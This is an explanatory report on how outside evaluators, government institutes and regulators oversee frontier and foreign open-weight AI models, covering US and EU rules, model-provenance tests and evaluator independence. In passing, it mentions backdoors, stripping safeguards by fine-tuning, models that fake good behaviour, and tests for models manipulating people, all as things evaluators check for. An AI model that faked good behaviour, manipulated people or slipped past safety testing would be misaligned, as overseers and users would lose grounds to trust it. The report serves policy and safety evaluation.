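# Bringing outside safety evaluators and foreign-developed AI models into one oversight process

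## What an oversight process for AI models consists of, and who takes part

An oversight process for AI models is a regular way of finding out what a model can do and how well its protections hold, then deciding whether to release it, buy it, restrict it or take it out of use. The companies that build the largest models do much of this checking themselves. Governments began taking part in 2023, and a small field of outside evaluators now works alongside both. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 report by the American public radio network NPR.

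Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for bringing in outsiders by pointing to the poor record of other industries in which companies assessed themselves. They think publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the facts that matter are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. A separate difficulty, whether or not a company is trusted, is that many of the models people use come from a developer in another country, over whom the overseer may have no legal authority.

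### The parties

The developer is the company or group that trained the model. A third-party evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer or its customer, that tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. Examples are SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. A government institute does similar testing with public money and can draw on national-security knowledge that private evaluators lack. A regulator has the legal power to demand documents, set conditions or forbid a product. The buyer, such as a hospital or a ministry, decides whether to use the model and on what terms. Purchasing matters to oversight because a buyer can turn down a model from any country without asking anyone's permission.

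The US government's AI institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models but has no mandate to approve or block them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, and assesses rival countries' systems, including for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off). An executive order of June 2026 similarly offers developers a voluntary window for showing the government "covered frontier models" early and rules out treating this as a licensing requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

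The mandate also requires the institute to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to secure US dominance in international standards. These duties could conflict with grading foreign models impartially, which matters to readers in third countries.

### Government institutes since 2023

The British government began building up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States set up an institute of the same name under President Biden, and the two signed a memorandum of understanding and began to prepare joint tests. In August 2024 the American institute signed its first testing agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The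 American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, which fits the wider shift under President Trump that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces. Testing continued, and in May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

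CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the text. By October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the centre as "recently renamed". Its earlier assessments still carry the name CAISI, including one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

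The centre is small relative to what people expect of it. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The AP also wrote, on 8 November, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some publication has since resumed. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft from the centre about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do. But the draft is a guide to method and doesn't replace the missing test reports on particular systems, which Congress had asked about in August.

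### What evaluators check

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. For these tests, the AI Security Institute runs large automated question sets and gives models software tools for tasks such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, and the institute compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

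A safeguard test measures whether the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model stop a determined user from using its dangerous capabilities. Developers usually run it after testing the capabilities themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes safety frameworks in which a developer must add protections if a capability result is above a set threshold, and then test whether those protections work.

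Evaluators have to assess what a model can do separately from how well its safety measures work. A tester with access only to the protected model cannot tell whether a model that refuses a request has the dangerous skill. For this reason, OpenAI has given outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of its models with and without the safety measures, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

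A safeguard test is much less useful for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (weights) and so remove its protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models to remove their protections. It is more useful to assess how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. OpenAI tried to do this when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. The company asked outsiders to review the method because few of them had the equipment to repeat the work.

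An audit covers more than either test. The auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a model can pass its tests while the company protects the model's weights poorly or runs a riskier system only internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much a reader must take on trust to accept an audit's conclusions. They estimate that the best current practice reaches the first level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

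A buyer learns very little just from a developer's statement that outsiders "assessed" a model. The Frontier Model Forum lists three different kinds of outside assessment: checking the developer's own tests, applying independent methods, and lending the developer extra staff or expertise. Lending staff may well improve the developer's work, but it doesn't give the buyer an independent judgment of the model.

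Even a good independent test does not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for that, and Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the test settings.

### The seven steps

An oversight process for AI models begins with choosing the models and ends with enforcing a decision about them. The people who carry out a step are not always the people accountable for it.

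1. Coverage. Somebody decides which models, and which versions of them, the process takes in. Where there is a law, the legislature or regulator does this; in voluntary testing it falls to the institute, and a buyer does it for its own purchases. Whoever drew the line answers for the models left outside it. UK AISI spent its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with training compute as one rough guide, and concedes that this could miss others that pose a risk.
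2. Evaluator. In voluntary testing the developer mostly picks the outside evaluator, and often pays. OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, some of whom decline it. The developer answers for the choice unless a regulator or buyer makes it instead.
3. Access. The developer of a closed model, which outsiders reach only through a service, grants access and answers for what it holds back. The evaluator answers for stating plainly what it did not get. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days with its Astra model before release and that it received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators, AEF-1, treats 20 as often necessary.
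4. Test. The evaluator runs the tests and answers for the method. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for its lightest, automated tier once checking and reporting are included, and several weeks for the fullest. By that yardstick, SecureBio's four days leave room for a quick screening and not much more.
5. Comparison. Somebody sets the results beside those for other models, or beside another evaluator's results for the same model. UK AISI runs its tests on publicly available systems to get a baseline. Between organisations this is often nobody's job, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.
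6. Decision. The developer decides on release, the buyer on purchase, and a regulator with the necessary power on whether the product may stay on the market. Each answers for its own decision and cannot pass it to the evaluator, who supplied evidence.
7. Action. The developer repairs, delays or withdraws the model, or a government bars it from its systems. With a closed model the developer can carry out most of this centrally. Once the weights are public, every host and user has to act separately, and the regulator or buyer who took the decision answers for whether anything happened.

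One round of testing is seldom enough. Developers fix the problems that testers find, and the testers then check the model again. A model that gains web search or further training after release may also no longer behave as the test report describes. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

The developer controls much of this process. It chooses the evaluator, grants access and decides whether to release the model. It may also control publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Some of the secrecy is justified, since a leaked account of a safeguard's weak points would help attackers, and companies in other industries show their auditors sensitive material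 under strict terms every year. Anthropic has gone further than most by agreeing to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to internal systems. But the developer can end this arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

### Closed models at home, open models from abroad

All of this assumes that the developer responds to evaluators. The developer of a foreign open-weight model may not, and the evaluator's position then changes almost completely.

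Outside evaluation improves in some ways when a model has open weights. Anyone can download the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, meet the developer's deadlines or get approval to publish. The evaluator can also examine the model's internals, switch off its refusals and repeat the test a year later on the same weights. Other researchers can check the result, which makes it more credible, a point that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes from earlier scholarship in favour of openness.

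The evaluator has little besides the model itself. Most open models come without their training code and data, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), and the weights are a very long list of numbers that nobody can read to find out what went into them. An audit is impossible if the developer will not open its records or let its staff talk. The evaluator may also get the model only on the day it is released to everyone. After that, nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use centrally, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes chains of modification and redistribution that often cross borders. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope are a natural place to monitor models, but the original restrictions on use do not reliably carry over when someone uploads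 a modified version, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Suppose a ministry wants to use one of two AI models to draft letters to citizens. Model A is closed, and its developer is domestic and cooperative. Model B is open-weight, and its foreign developer does not reply to enquiries.

For Model A, the ministry's evaluator signs an agreement, gets two weeks of access to an early version, with and without safeguards, and can question the engineers. It never holds the weights, and the developer reads the report before anyone else. If the evaluator finds a serious flaw, the developer can repair the service for every customer at once. For Model B, the evaluator downloads the weights the same afternoon and tests for as long as the budget lasts. It cannot ask what the training data contained or whether the developer's own tests found the same flaw. The ministry can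 refuse Model B or repair its own copy, but neither step changes anyone else's copy.

"Foreign" and "open-weight" are separate properties, and real cases often combine them. A closed foreign model is probably the hardest to oversee. The evaluator can use the service only on the developer's terms, cannot inspect the weights and cannot count on cooperation, while every request may send users' data abroad. A domestic firm can, by contrast, run an open foreign model on its own machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on a foreign-operated service from possession of a model that can run under national control. It reports a proposal to reserve stricter purchasing and security rules for models that an adversary's firms develop, control or operate remotely. Public weights hosted domestically would be exempt from those rules unless foreign control, remote access or exposure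 of data continued. This seems a sensible way to handle data and control, but it does not address flaws or backdoors already in the weights.

Even the label on a model can mislead. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, counts an open-weight family as Chinese if its original developer is headquartered in China, and labels a family "mixed" if some of its releases are downloadable and others are available only as a service. A domestic company could also fine-tune Model B and sell the result under its own name. The regulator could then question and fine that company, but the company might know no more about Model B's training than anyone else who had downloaded it, and the ministry might not know that it was buying a version of Model B.

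## Deciding which models are covered and tracing where they come from

A company can sell Model B under another name, so coverage depends on how the rules define a covered model and on whether anyone can tell if a product meets that definition.

Lawmakers have so far decided which models to cover based on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in a test. Any of these criteria can cover Model A fairly easily, but Model B is harder to cover under all three.

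### Computing power and revenue

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of models in this category have extra testing and security duties. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and giving the weights away does not exempt a model above the threshold. On paper, Model B therefore falls into this category if its training used enough compute.

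Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. So one of the best open-weight models of its day was at about a third of the EU threshold. If the developer of Model B did not publish these figures, an evaluator could count the parameters in the downloaded file but could not work out how much text the developer had used.

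Most derivative models are not covered either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

A revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. Illinois uses one in SB 315, and California's 2025 law reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under such a threshold, Model A's developer is covered if it is a large company, but a start-up with an equally capable model is not. Whether Model B is covered depends on who owns its developer. Alibaba, which owns the Qwen models, has revenue far above any such threshold, but an independent laboratory with a comparable model could fall below it. Revenue is also a poor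 guide to how widely a free model has spread, because downloads earn the developer nothing.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States decides which models to cover by their capability, and only in cybersecurity. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could far outpace people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems and to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to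 break into computers.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Developers and researchers learn the results only "as appropriate".

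The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order sets the 30 days before release to those partners, although some press reports place them before public release. The section does not authorise a compulsory licence or preclearance. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that an earlier version had 90 days, and that the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying their releases.

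Giving access to a model is the only voluntary part of the US framework. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of being labelled, and can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's public criteria. A US developer has to ask whether it is over the threshold, because it cannot work this out from public criteria as a developer in Europe can.

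Model A's developer can do so and hand the model over early. The NSA could download Model B and label it, but the label alone doesn't require the developer to do anything, and the early-access period has passed once the weights are public. Wherever it was developed, a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Sacks also expects the framework to apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. If the agencies read it that way, a foreign model that catches up with American ones a few months later might not count, even though anyone could download it.

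### What the agencies published, and who takes part

The agencies published neither the benchmark nor the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later the White House said the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that those present agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

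In a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, the government refused on 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national-security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the August reports that it was unclassified. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, about which trusted partners could have a model before release. So the government and the companies seem to have been running some version of the process five weeks before they had a finished framework.

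It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Forlini reported that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says it is still an open question which models it covers.

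The order's text does not exclude foreign developers. But the framework covers closed models and expressly exempts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and procurement. France's Mistral, which TechCentral.ie (2026) lists among the makers of open models, could at most submit any models it keeps closed. The companies that reporters identified as attending the August meeting are all American, and the government has not published a list of participants. There is no public evidence that any foreign developer takes part.

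### What the House committees found

The models that the framework leaves out are already in wide use. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American companies. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigation is a political document. The Republican committee chairmen who released it, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue throughout for less dependence on China, and some of their evidence is in a classified annex. Their account of what the companies do is probably more reliable than their warnings about what could follow, because much of that account comes from the companies themselves.

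Starting in April, the committees sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics, according to the chairmen's foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the report.

Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one that was embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,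 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere sold Composer 2 as its own model but had built it on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The evidence for the wider economy is weaker. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository, but a downloaded model may never be used, and its user may not be an American firm. The committees also drew on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These data could overstate use in the wider economy, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, or understate it, because the service has no record of companies that run models on their own machines.

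Nobody has a better count because companies download the weights without a contract, so the developer has no list of customers. A renamed version can then pass into another firm's product without anyone having to name the original. For example, a buyer of Composer 2 would have had no reason to look up test results for Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on.

Few replies have been published. None of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment from Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The most substantial criticism is in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), which calls the chairmen "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks. Uren argues that any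 AI system might have flaws that ordinary tests cannot detect, and that companies should guard against them wherever a model comes from. This is a fair objection to treating Chinese origin as a danger in itself, but tracing remains just as useful, because a buyer who learns of a flaw in a model, American or Chinese, needs to know whether its own product contains that model.

### Testing a model's descent

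A model can descend from another through fine-tuning, which starts from the other model's weights, or through distillation, which trains a model on the other model's outputs. A distilled model may have started from random weights. The House chairmen accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale.

An evaluator would start with the base model that the developer names, the licence and the configuration files. DoorDash checks the files it downloads against cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. A matching hash confirms that a copy is identical to the published original, but changing one weight changes the hash, so hashes cannot connect a fine-tuned model to its parent. Licence notices could help trace a model, but developers very often leave them out. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues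 in which 95.8% of the Hugging Face models with "permissive" licences lacked the licence text that those licences require. A missing notice is therefore weak evidence that somebody is hiding something.

If the evaluator has the weights of both models, it can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the null hypothesis (the assumption to be disproved) that the two models began from independent random weights. The units within a layer of a neural network can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. If the two models are unrelated, a shuffled copy of one should resemble the other about as much as the unshuffled version does. If the evaluator makes 99 shuffled copies of one model, and the unshuffled version resembles the other model more than any of the copies do, the p-value is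 1 in 100. This means that unrelated models would give a result this strong at most once in 100 tries, so the evaluator can set the rate of false alarms in advance. The tests correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models.

Someone disguising a copied model can also shuffle its units or change its architecture. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test for that case that matches the activity inside the two models, but it no longer gives exact p-values.

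A company that sells its version of Model B as an online service will not normally hand over the weights, so the evaluator can examine only the outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models. The test flags the suspect as a derivative if its outputs match the possible parent's statistically significantly more often than they match those of the unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95% (5 to 10 of every 100 models it flagged were not derivatives) and a recall of 80–90% (it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 derivatives).

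These rates might not hold in a survey of real products. The largest models in the experiment had four billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies like Anysphere build on. Precision also falls when derivatives are rare. If 100 out of 1,000 products derive from Model B, a test that detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 7% of unrelated products would flag 85 products correctly and 63 wrongly.

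Heavy fine-tuning makes a model answer less like its parent, so an output test will probably miss more of the derivatives that have changed most. Comparing weights is more reliable, and Zhu and colleagues found that it still worked after a great deal of further training. If a distilled model started from its own random weights, comparing weights will find no link to its teacher, which is correct because no weights were copied. An output test might flag the same model because it has learned to answer like its teacher, but could not show whether it was a modified copy or an imitation. A rule about models "derived from" Model B should therefore state whether imitations count.

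Both tests also need a candidate parent to compare with, and two models fine-tuned from the same base can look related even though neither comes from the other. The ministry would spend less if it made the seller name the base model in the contract and used the tests as a check. If the results contradict the seller's claim, the ministry has good reason to ask for the training records.

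## Choosing outside evaluators and keeping them independent

Once the ministry knows that a product contains Model B, it must choose and pay an evaluator itself, because nobody has offered to test it. Model A's developer has probably hired an evaluator already, so the ministry has to judge how far to trust a report it did not commission. In both cases, it needs to know whether the evaluator is competent and who could punish the evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

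### What to check

An evaluator's competence is hard to establish because evaluators have not agreed on how to test AI well. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said results get noisier when a test moves from one model to several agents acting together. An evaluator therefore has to notice when its own test has gone wrong. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic looks for this skill, among others, and gives the example of a model that fakes good behaviour.

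A track record helps an overseer choose an evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) would require evaluators to have experience in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and strong security practices. An overseer could also run its own trial, such as planting a flaw in a small open model and seeing whether the evaluator finds it.

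Security matters because an evaluator may hold unreleased models or notes on unfixed weaknesses. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The overseer should ask what shares the evaluator and its staff own, and who owns shares in the evaluator. Many people who can test a frontier model used to work for a company that makes one, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they often cannot sell their shares until some time after they leave. A rival's stake in the evaluator can matter as much as the developer's, since a rival gains from a harsh report.

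Doing other business with the developer is a separate risk to an evaluator's independence. The best-known example comes from accounting, where Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie recount that when signs of fraud appeared, the firm ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

A developer's power to choose its evaluator may damage independence more than any fee. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften its report even if it takes no money. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both pick their own reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents the developer's discretion as good practice, saying that a developer may bring in assessors at the times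 and depths most likely to produce "meaningful test signals". That is sensible advice for a company trying to improve its model, but a buyer also wants the tests that the company would rather not commission.

Finally, the evaluator must have permission to do the work. The American benchmark for advanced hacking skills is classified, so a firm without security-cleared staff cannot run it. Under export controls like those the US government applied to Anthropic in June, an evaluator abroad might also need a licence to receive an unreleased American model. Model B raises fewer legal difficulties because its weights are public, but the ministry may want an evaluator with separate machines, to keep an untested model off the ministry's network. The ministry should also ask about the evaluator's government work, because a firm that does defence work for one country will have trouble persuading anyone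 else that it judges a rival country's models fairly.

### Who pays the evaluator

When the developer pays, money arrives quickly and the budget can grow with the amount of testing. But the evaluator comes to depend on the developer, especially if it is a small firm with one large contract. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives systematically biased findings towards what managers wanted. This arrangement also provides no money to test a foreign model like Model B, whose developer has not asked for a test.

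An evaluator can instead raise its own money, as METR has done. On 14 August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That is about seven times the yearly budget of the US government's centre, although donors may spread their payments over several years. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. An undated Effective Altruism Forum post by elizabethbarnes (Beth Barnes, METR's founder) describes an earlier, less strict policy, under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

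METR uses a large amount of free access to developers' models, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew this access, METR's income would not fall, but its work would become slower or more expensive.

Donors can have interests of their own, too. David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. For example, METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address money from their investors.

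Private donors also fund work that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI to test whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to do everything its mandate requires, so it is to use the tests to enforce the AI Act. Enforcement therefore depends partly on donors continuing to give.

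Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Those spending figures seem to be the companies' total capital spending, so the real contributions would probably be smaller. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate after working with a single developer for a set period.

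A fund like this removes the direct commercial tie, and it could pay for a test of Model B without an invitation. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company could leave after an embarrassing report, and a foreign developer might never join. Rotating evaluators would also be difficult, because probably very few organisations can test the largest models.

Governments can also fund evaluators outside their own institutes. METR has received funding from UK AISI and has a small technical contract with the EU's AI Office. A government can test a foreign open-weight model whenever it likes and can charge developers for the cost of supervision. But it can also cut an evaluator's budget or put pressure on it, and a state institute may have its own conflict of interest, as the American centre does.

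Any source of funding can compromise an evaluator's independence. An evaluator with several unrelated funders is probably more independent than one with a single respectable funder, because it can keep operating if one withdraws.

### Accenture's appointment at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as their developer intends, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. This is not a $1 billion fee from Anthropic to Accenture, though Anthropic also funds Accenture's evaluation work directly.

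Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that they run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report on Anthropic's Claude models could endanger its evaluation contract and put off clients.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The letter's minimum terms, as quoted in The Straits Times, were that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

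Accenture seems to meet most of these terms. It is a large listed company that Anthropic does not own or run, and there is no public sign that its pay depends on what it finds. The difficulty is its joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture could meet the terms as written only by arguing that the group is too small to count as "significant", which is hard to reconcile with the companies' decision to create a dedicated group.

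Anthropic published its own conditions for evaluators of frontier models four weeks later. It asks for expertise, independence, freedom to publish, and access to information about how the company trained the models and how their safeguards work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, to be independent, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could fairly reply that Anthropic's money is a tiny part of its total revenue, but that defence is weaker for the staff at Faculty whose jobs may depend on this contract.

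Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem. It says that pooled or government money should pay for evaluators in the long term, and that until then it will use different arrangements with different evaluators. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Having more customers would reduce Accenture's dependence on Anthropic, but it would also tie more of its business to the AI industry.

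By mid-October Anthropic had given employee-level access only to METR. CNA reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A ministry that wants to buy Claude could treat a Faculty report as the work of a skilled contractor, but it should ask an evaluator without a sales partnership for a second opinion on the findings that matter most to its decision.

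A developer can influence an evaluation even when it doesn't pay for it, as METR's arrangements show. Tom's Guide reported that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text and disclosed these terms, so readers can at least take them into account.

### When the law requires an outside evaluator

The European Union comes closest to a general rule. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must test these models themselves and also have independent external evaluators test them.

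The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the external test if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model that the code accepts as a reference. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the rule when demand for testing is high.

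To qualify under the code, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and proper information security, and must have agreed to protect commercial secrets. These conditions cover skill and confidentiality but include little about money. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve, and the AI Office has held a workshop on the same question.

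The code binds a foreign developer only if the developer signs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. The AI Act still applies to developers that don't sign, and it lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. For Model B, this power is more useful than the code because the experts would not need the developer's help.

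Illinois's SB 315 is stricter but covers fewer companies. It requires annual independent audits of the safety practices of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI* (2026). The legislature sent the bill to Governor Pritzker on 26 June 2026. He had indicated that he would sign it, and it becomes law after 60 days unless he vetoes it. Its effective date is 1 January 2027.

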